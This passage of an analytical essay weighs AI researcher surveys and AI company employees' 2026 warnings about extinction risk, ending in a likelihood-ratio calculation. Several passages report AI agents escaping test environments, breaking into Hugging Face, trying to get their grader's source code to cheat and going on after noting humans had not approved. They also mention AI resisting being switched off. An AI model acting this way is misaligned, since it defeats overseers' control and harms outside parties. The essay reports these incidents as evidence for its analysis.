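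### Wording and forecasting records

The answers to the three extinction questions from 2023 are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet people asked the narrower question gave a mean estimate of 19.4%, while those asked the general one gave 16.2%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Naming a cause probably made extinction easier to imagine.

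Wording had an even larger effect on the dates. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked others about every occupation instead, which sounds like nearly the same question, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

In a related study from 2023, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI almost a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X". If researchers responded in the same way, the 5% would mean very little. AI Impacts doubts that they would, since someone who meant one in a million would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those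 of the rest. If a little reflection were enough to shrink the estimate, theirs should have been much lower.

Researchers also have a poor record of predicting their own field. In 2023 their combined forecast gave AI even odds of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026, about 24 years before that date, although a single early success can't refute a forecast of even odds.

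Being close to the technology may not help much in forecasting it, even a few months ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of AI experts since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so they gave the questions some thought. In spring 2026 the institute asked them how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' median was 3.4 hours. Superforecasters, who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, said 3.5 hours, and the general public said 3.

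The surveys don't show that researchers who underestimate AI's progress also underestimate its danger. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines that could do every task moved 13 years closer, while the answers about extinction hardly changed. Either researchers think the danger has little to do with the date, or 5% is the answer they give when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

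### Are AI researchers insiders on this question?

AI researchers may be in the same position as the chemists who made leaded gasoline, whose expertise didn't cover the harm it caused. Someone who improves image recognition knows things the public doesn't, but that knowledge may not help them judge whether people could control a machine much more capable than themselves.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking 111 AI experts how well they knew various concepts. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off, and it is central to many arguments that AI could be catastrophic. The figure was 33% for the AI alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what people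 intend.

The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least concerned. Field suggests that better communication of the basic concepts would help, which assumes that people are unconcerned because they haven't met the arguments. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger, and people who find the idea silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary, so their unfamiliarity with it isn't evidence that the danger is real. Field's sample was also small, the response rate was 10%, and most of the few safety researchers in it came from a single fellowship.

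Despite this unfamiliarity, about 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both. They presumably think that the danger is real and that others exaggerate it. That position is coherent, but neither an endorser nor a rebutter would express it.

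Knowing more about today's systems might not settle the matter. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests on a popular technology podcast made about AI. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about current facts. An insider's main advantage is knowledge of current facts, so it helps less on this question than it helped the engineers who had inspected the shuttle's seals.

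### Company researchers and academics

Insiders at the leading AI companies know some things that professors don't, such as how well unreleased models perform. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left them, and nine were academics. The researchers discussed what happens if AI takes over AI research, so that each generation of systems builds a better one. Twenty of the 25 named this among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

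That 80% doesn't represent AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", others at workshops on subjects such as self-improving models, and the rest through contacts and recommendations. Only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to talk. The interviews are more useful for showing how people who have thought about the subject reason about it and where they disagree.

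Participants mostly agreed that AI would first become very good at coding and then gradually take over research. They disagreed about what would follow. The academics were more sceptical that progress would become explosive, though one professor said that humans would become the bottleneck and that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to reserve their most capable systems for internal use. If that happens, the public will see less of what company researchers see, and outsiders will depend on insiders even more.

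The gap between the two groups has at least three possible explanations. Company researchers may have seen evidence that academics haven't. People who already expected explosive progress may have been more eager to join the companies, just as some fields attract people who already worry. Or academics may be too cautious, because AI has a reputation for falling short of what was promised. An outsider should give extra weight to the company researchers only under the first explanation and perhaps the third. Surveying the same people before and after they joined a company would help distinguish the first two.

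Academic opinion may also have moved since. By November 2026 Vincent Conitzer, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, was writing that self-improving AI had been an abstract, futuristic idea until recently but now seemed plausible. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that nobody yet has a clear framework for thinking about how it would turn out.

"Industry" can also include very different employers. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers at firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But most of the world's AI engineers work for companies that use AI rather than build the most advanced models, so a survey of industry as a whole provides little evidence about the views of the few thousand people who build those models.

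### What the silent majority thinks

People tell two simple stories about the AI researchers who say nothing in public: that nearly all of them are secretly terrified, or that nearly all of them think the danger is nonsense and can't be bothered to say so.

The 2023 survey rules out both, at least for that year, whatever the nonrespondents thought. About 1,560 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and about 1,140 gave it less. Even if every nonrespondent had belonged to the other group, the first group would be about 8% of the 20,000 people contacted, and the second about 6%. Under more realistic assumptions about who replied, both groups are large.

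Many researchers also hold mixed views. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and others of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Only about a fifth of the scientists were simply positive. In a survey by AAAI (2025) with 475 respondents, 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing human-level AI. In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce human-level AI, which may be why some respondents felt no urgency to speak. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of disaster, a good chance of great benefits and no quick route to either has little to say in an open letter.

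Opinion may have shifted towards caution by late 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), published in November, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% preferred slower progress. But the 2023 question asked which speed would make people most optimistic, and stopping was not among the answers. A different question or a different group of respondents could account for some of the rise. To measure how much opinion has changed, researchers would have to ask the 2023 question, word for word, of a new sample from the same six conferences and journals.

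## Read the public statements of AI company staff

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Unlike tobacco executives, who denied for decades that cigarettes caused cancer, these executives conceded in writing, early in their industry's boom, that AI might kill everyone, so an employee who repeated this was not contradicting the boss.

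For the next three years, outsiders heard from worried staff mostly when somebody left. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, had left Google earlier that month so that he could speak freely about its dangers. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to new products, and the "Right to Warn" letter followed within weeks. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned with a letter saying the world was in peril from several crises, including AI. An outsider might expect a few such departures a year from companies with thousands of staff, whether or not the danger is real.

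### More than 1,300 signatures

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, that AI could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control it, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back an international project to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over AI research.

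The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 1,171 soon afterwards and, according to Willison, 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the letter.

To estimate what share of the staff signed, an outsider needs to know how many people could have. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Google and Meta employ many people who have nothing to do with frontier AI, so the total for all the companies is a guess. If it was between 12,000 and 25,000, 5% to 11% signed. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn counted 394 of its employees on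 what was apparently the same petition.

Staff risked little by signing once the leaders had signed. Suppose that without management's support, 5% of worried staff and 0.1% of unworried staff would have signed. A signature would then multiply the odds that someone was worried by 50. With the chief executive's name at the top, perhaps 12% of worried staff and 4% of unworried staff would sign, so a signature would multiply the odds by only 3. Not signing would become only slightly better evidence that someone was unworried, because most worried staff still wouldn't sign. It would multiply the odds of worry by 0.92 instead of 0.95. A refusal from a chief scientist would be stronger evidence, since chief scientists all knew about the letter.

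Some people still saw a downside to giving their names. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the list from the first day. It has 267 anonymous signatories, nearly a quarter of the total. They may have feared their employers or just not wanted strangers to contact them.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Company leaders had the same problem as the three engineers in the earlier discussion of hidden opinion, who each waited for the other two. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among these leaders that AI might soon have to slow down but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

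Schulman was writing about coordination, though, not extinction. The letter gives no probability of extinction and doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who thought extinction was 50% likely could sign it, as could someone who put the chance at one in a thousand and wanted a precaution. Some signatories' comments show this range. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that humanity must slow down to survive, while Laura Weidinger of Google wrote about governance and the public interest. An outsider can count all 1,324 signatories as endorsing the claim that AI might outrun human control, but not the claim that it will probably kill everyone.

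The signatures may even be good news. In a blog post the next day, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi took the level of support as a reason for more hope that humanity will survive. An outsider can learn from the letter that staff are more worried than expected and still conclude that disaster is less likely, if the letter makes an agreement to slow down more likely.

### Coxon's resignation and the replies

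By early September, senior people at OpenAI were publicly expressing doubts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, posted that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure.

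On 8 September, a few hours after Clark's post, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years training AI models, most of them at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by 2030. He denied that this was marketing. He wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

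Two senior researchers still at Anthropic backed him within hours. VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote both in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Marks was speaking for himself, not for the company.

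Dozens of people in the industry then publicly supported Coxon, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of surviving. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term. Within a week, the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

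In early October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he thought was no longer good enough. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week it shelved a model that had failed the company's own safety tests, which could be a sign that the checks were working or that Robinson had a point.

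Unlike the lone dissenters in the earlier cases, Coxon and Robinson were not telling the public about a danger that their employers denied. According to Slashdot, Coxon disagreed with Anthropic's leaders specifically about whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an end to the race. He and the leaders seem to have agreed that the technology might kill everyone, so his resignation is better evidence of how strongly he objected to racing than of how likely the disaster is.

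### Testimony and measurement

Most of what the public learned in these months was testimony. The table separates it from what somebody counted or investigated.

| Claim | Who made it | How they know |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is above 10% | Hubinger | It is his own estimate |
| Executives are more frightened in private than in the press | Coxon | He heard them, but has published no record |
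| Concern rises with seniority | Marks | His impression of colleagues |
| OpenAI doesn't take enough care | Robinson | He worked on its safety team |
| 1,324 people signed the July letter | The organisers | They counted |
| More than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped their test environments | OpenAI and outside investigators | They examined the agents' records |

Hubinger knows his own opinion better than anyone else does, but nobody has published a survey of what staff at these companies believe. One former researcher told CNN that a majority would say there was "some chance" of AI killing everyone, but "some chance" could mean 1% or 50%.

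Coxon's remark about executives is the kind of claim that documents eventually settled in the case of tobacco. As with tobacco, there is more worry in private than in public, but the gap is much smaller because Amodei and others had already acknowledged the danger publicly. VandeHei and Allen provide some support for the remark. They had been talking to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI for months, and found them "increasingly spooked". Most of these private conversations took place before the public outcry, but reporters choose whom to call, and frightened people may be keener to talk.

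If Marks is right that senior staff are more worried, there are at least three possible reasons. Senior staff see unreleased models and internal test results, which may have worried them. They also tend to have joined earlier, when a company that talked constantly about danger attracted few people who thought the danger was nonsense. Or perhaps managers promote people who share their worries. Only the first reason would make the seniority pattern evidence of danger. An outsider could distinguish between the three by comparing senior and junior employees who joined in the same year, and by finding out what they thought when they joined.

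### Five explanations for the outcry

Staff may have been worried for years and only now felt able to say so. If so, we would expect them to have voiced the worry privately before the summer, and the outcry to have followed a change in what was safe to say. The reporters' conversations fit this explanation, and so does the July letter, because in the threshold model a long public list of names can lead many more people to speak. Some staff also told CNN that they would lose bargaining power once AI could do their jobs, so they might speak up in 2026 even if they were no more frightened than in 2025.

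If people were copying one another, later speakers should repeat earlier speakers' reasons and have no evidence of their own. Pachocki and Clark wrote before Coxon, so they can't have been copying him. Hubinger and Marks are experts with their own estimates and impressions. Copying is more plausible among the dozens who came after them, and among people who signed the letter without comment. Only 76 signatories commented, and several of them drew on their own work. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years testing what AI can do and called the recent pace "a shock", and Dawn Song of Meta cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws. But people with something of their own to add are the most likely to comment, so the other thousand or so signatories may have had less evidence of their own.

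AI companies could also have worried employees because they recruit people who are already worried. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, and Hubinger studied the dangers of advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before he joined. If recruitment is the main cause, employees should have been about as worried when they applied as they are now, and worry should be most common at Anthropic and on safety teams. Coxon's account partly fits, since he thought staff at Anthropic understood the risks well, whereas those at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". But he trained models rather than working on safety, and the letter's signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

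According to VandeHei and Allen, critics suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI are hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would suit established companies. Nolan reports that Anthropic had filed in June to go public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was preparing its own offering. If the critics are right, warnings should come from people with a stake in the company, make its product sound impressive, and call for rules that newcomers would find harder to meet.

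Amodei's signature fits that prediction, and a slowdown would tend to protect whoever is ahead, but Coxon's resignation doesn't fit it. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon told Axios he had left two months before his Anthropic equity would vest, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. Hubinger's statement that the company has no plan for its biggest problem would also be an odd way to attract investors. Thomas's offer to give up his equity is weaker evidence than Coxon's departure, because nobody has accepted it.

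Critics disagree about whether talk of extinction helps business. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks it brings in billions from investors, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, calls it the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Even if Marcus is right, the people who talk about extinction may not be doing so to attract investment.

The remaining explanation is that events changed people's minds. According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), investigators found that one OpenAI agent led the break-in at Hugging Face and about 700 others followed. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did. If such incidents caused the outcry, we would expect people who used to be calm to have become worried in 2026 and to cite the incidents. Clark's "for the first time" fits this well. Christiano said that recent progress had changed his view,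 and Marks and Robinson pointed to the escapes.

These explanations can all be partly true. The incidents probably explain much of the timing, and an older worry explains why so many people were ready to speak. The commercial motive explains what executives say better than it explains what Coxon did. It is hard to tell how much recruitment and copying contributed without knowing what these people thought a year or two earlier.

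How much an outsider should learn from the staff's worry depends on its cause. If the incidents caused it, most of the evidence is public, and anyone who has read the investigators' findings should not count the incidents again each time an employee mentions them. If staff have seen something worse in unreleased models, their worry is evidence that outsiders can't get anywhere else.

### Those who rejected the warnings

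LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he has "zero concerns" about the escapes and isn't worried at all about extinction. He blames the incidents on test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed", and says the agents did exactly what people had asked. He also thinks many people in AI safety are pushing the agenda of effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose members have long worried about AI, and that the movement makes them paranoid.

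Outsiders can check part of this against the investigators' findings, which don't support the idea that the agents were simply following instructions. NPR reports that most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get the source code of the software that would grade them, although they had already found a way to cheat. Some noted that humans had not approved of what they were doing and carried on. LeCun could still be right that better security would have stopped them. The main disagreement is whether developers can keep building secure enough environments as agents get better at breaking out. LeCun runs a new AI company, AMI Labs, so he has a commercial interest too.

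In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that Coxon can testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, and sees good reason to think at least some of them are sincere. He sees less reason to credit them with expertise outside their technical work. He says he has never seen anyone explain carefully how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to destroy humanity to killing every person.

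His objection is weaker against the narrower claim that people might lose control of AI, because staff who train and test these systems have relevant expertise on that.

Two rejections came from the US government. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop", and that markets, cooperation within the industry and work with the government could limit the harm. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) notes that he had helped lead failed negotiations with Anthropic over military use of its models, after which the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain threat. Constantin's *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026) reports that President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and that he worried about losing to China. The fear of losing to China is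 a reason not to slow down even if the danger is real, so it gives an outsider little evidence about how large the danger is.

### Doubters who say nothing

None of these four people worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. NPR found that many AI researchers shared Coxon's concerns but not all did, so some people inside the companies presumably doubt them too. Jack Hopkins, who writes a political newsletter, wrote in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026) that "Nobody at Anthropic denied it", and he thought this should startle readers.

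He was writing the day after the resignation. Suppose that 1,000 of Anthropic's staff disagreed with Coxon, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of saying so publicly within a day. The chance of hearing no denial would be 37%. If each had a one in 100 chance of speaking, the chance of hearing no denial would be below one in 20,000. So the lack of denials is strong evidence only if doubters were fairly likely to speak, and they might not have been, for several reasons.

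A doubter at Anthropic would contradict both the chief executive and frightened colleagues. Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that some staff at AI companies had sought counselling or taken time off because of their fears, and few people want to publicly tell a distressed colleague that the fear is silly. Companies about to sell shares also usually ask staff to say little about the business, though that ought to restrain worried staff as much as doubters. Coxon's claim was also hard to deny, because he wrote that AI *could* kill everyone, and somebody who thinks the chance is 1% can't honestly call that false.

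Worried staff had reasons to keep quiet too. Marcus, who is no ally of Coxon's, describes people spreading falsehoods about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Seeing this happen to the first person to speak out would discourage some of the others. Still, worried staff at these companies probably spoke more readily than doubters in September 2026, because their leaders were on record and so many colleagues were speaking up. The reverse was true at OpenAI in early 2024, when its exit agreements penalised criticism.

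### How far to move

In the first stage of the calculation, an outsider estimates how many staff are "worried", meaning they think the claim that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years is at least 10% likely to be true. CNN reported dozens of public supporters, and nobody seems to have counted the opponents. Suppose there were 50 supporters and 5 opponents among the staff. If worried staff speak 20 times as readily as the rest, the speaking-rate formula gives odds of 10/20, so 33% of staff are worried. If they speak five times as readily, 67% are, and if both groups speak equally readily, 91% are.

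The second stage needs a change because people like Hubinger assign a probability to AI killing everyone, rather than believing that it will. The useful evidence is how far their work has moved that probability. Two employees might both tell a reporter 10%, but one who joined at 1% has, if they reason well, seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11 (odds of 0.111 divided by odds of 0.0101), while one who joined at 10% has learned nothing on balance.

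Employees of these companies have mostly seen the same evidence, so it is safer to treat them all as a single adviser than as thousands. Assume that worried staff are now at 10% and that the rest have not moved either way. Averaging over the whole staff on the scale of odds gives

likelihood ratio = (odds now / odds on joining)^(share worried)

The table combines the stages under cautious, middling and generous assumptions.

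| Assumptions | Share worried | Their estimate on joining | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 33% | 8% | 1.1 | 1.1% | 21% |
| Middling | 67% | 4% | 1.9 | 1.9% | 32% |
| Generous | 91% | 1% | 8.8 | 8.2% | 69% |

Under the moderate assumptions, someone who started with a 1% estimate of extinction risk should move to about 2% and still think extinction very unlikely, while someone who started at 20% should move to about a third.

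In the last column, an outsider ends up far more worried than the employees who persuaded them. That makes sense only if the outsider's 20% rests on good reasons that the employees haven't taken into account. Someone who reached 20% by reading the same arguments and incident reports as the staff has much less to learn from them. If half of what moved the staff was already in the outsider's estimate, the ratio shrinks to its square root, and the middling case then moves 1% to 1.4% and 20% to 26%. An outsider who had no reasons of their own and simply adopted the worried employees' figure would end at 10% from either starting point, so someone at 20% should become less worried.

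The statements could even be slight evidence of safety. Suppose, in the cautious case, that what the unworried two thirds saw at work had lowered their estimates from 4% to 3%. The ratio would then be 0.89, and an outsider's estimate would fall from 20% to about 18%.

The estimate on joining is the more important of the two guesses. In the middling case, lowering it from 4% to 1% raises the ratio from 1.9 to 4.9, while raising the share of worried staff from 67% to 91% raises the ratio only to 2.4. A survey of staff before and after they joined would supply the missing number.
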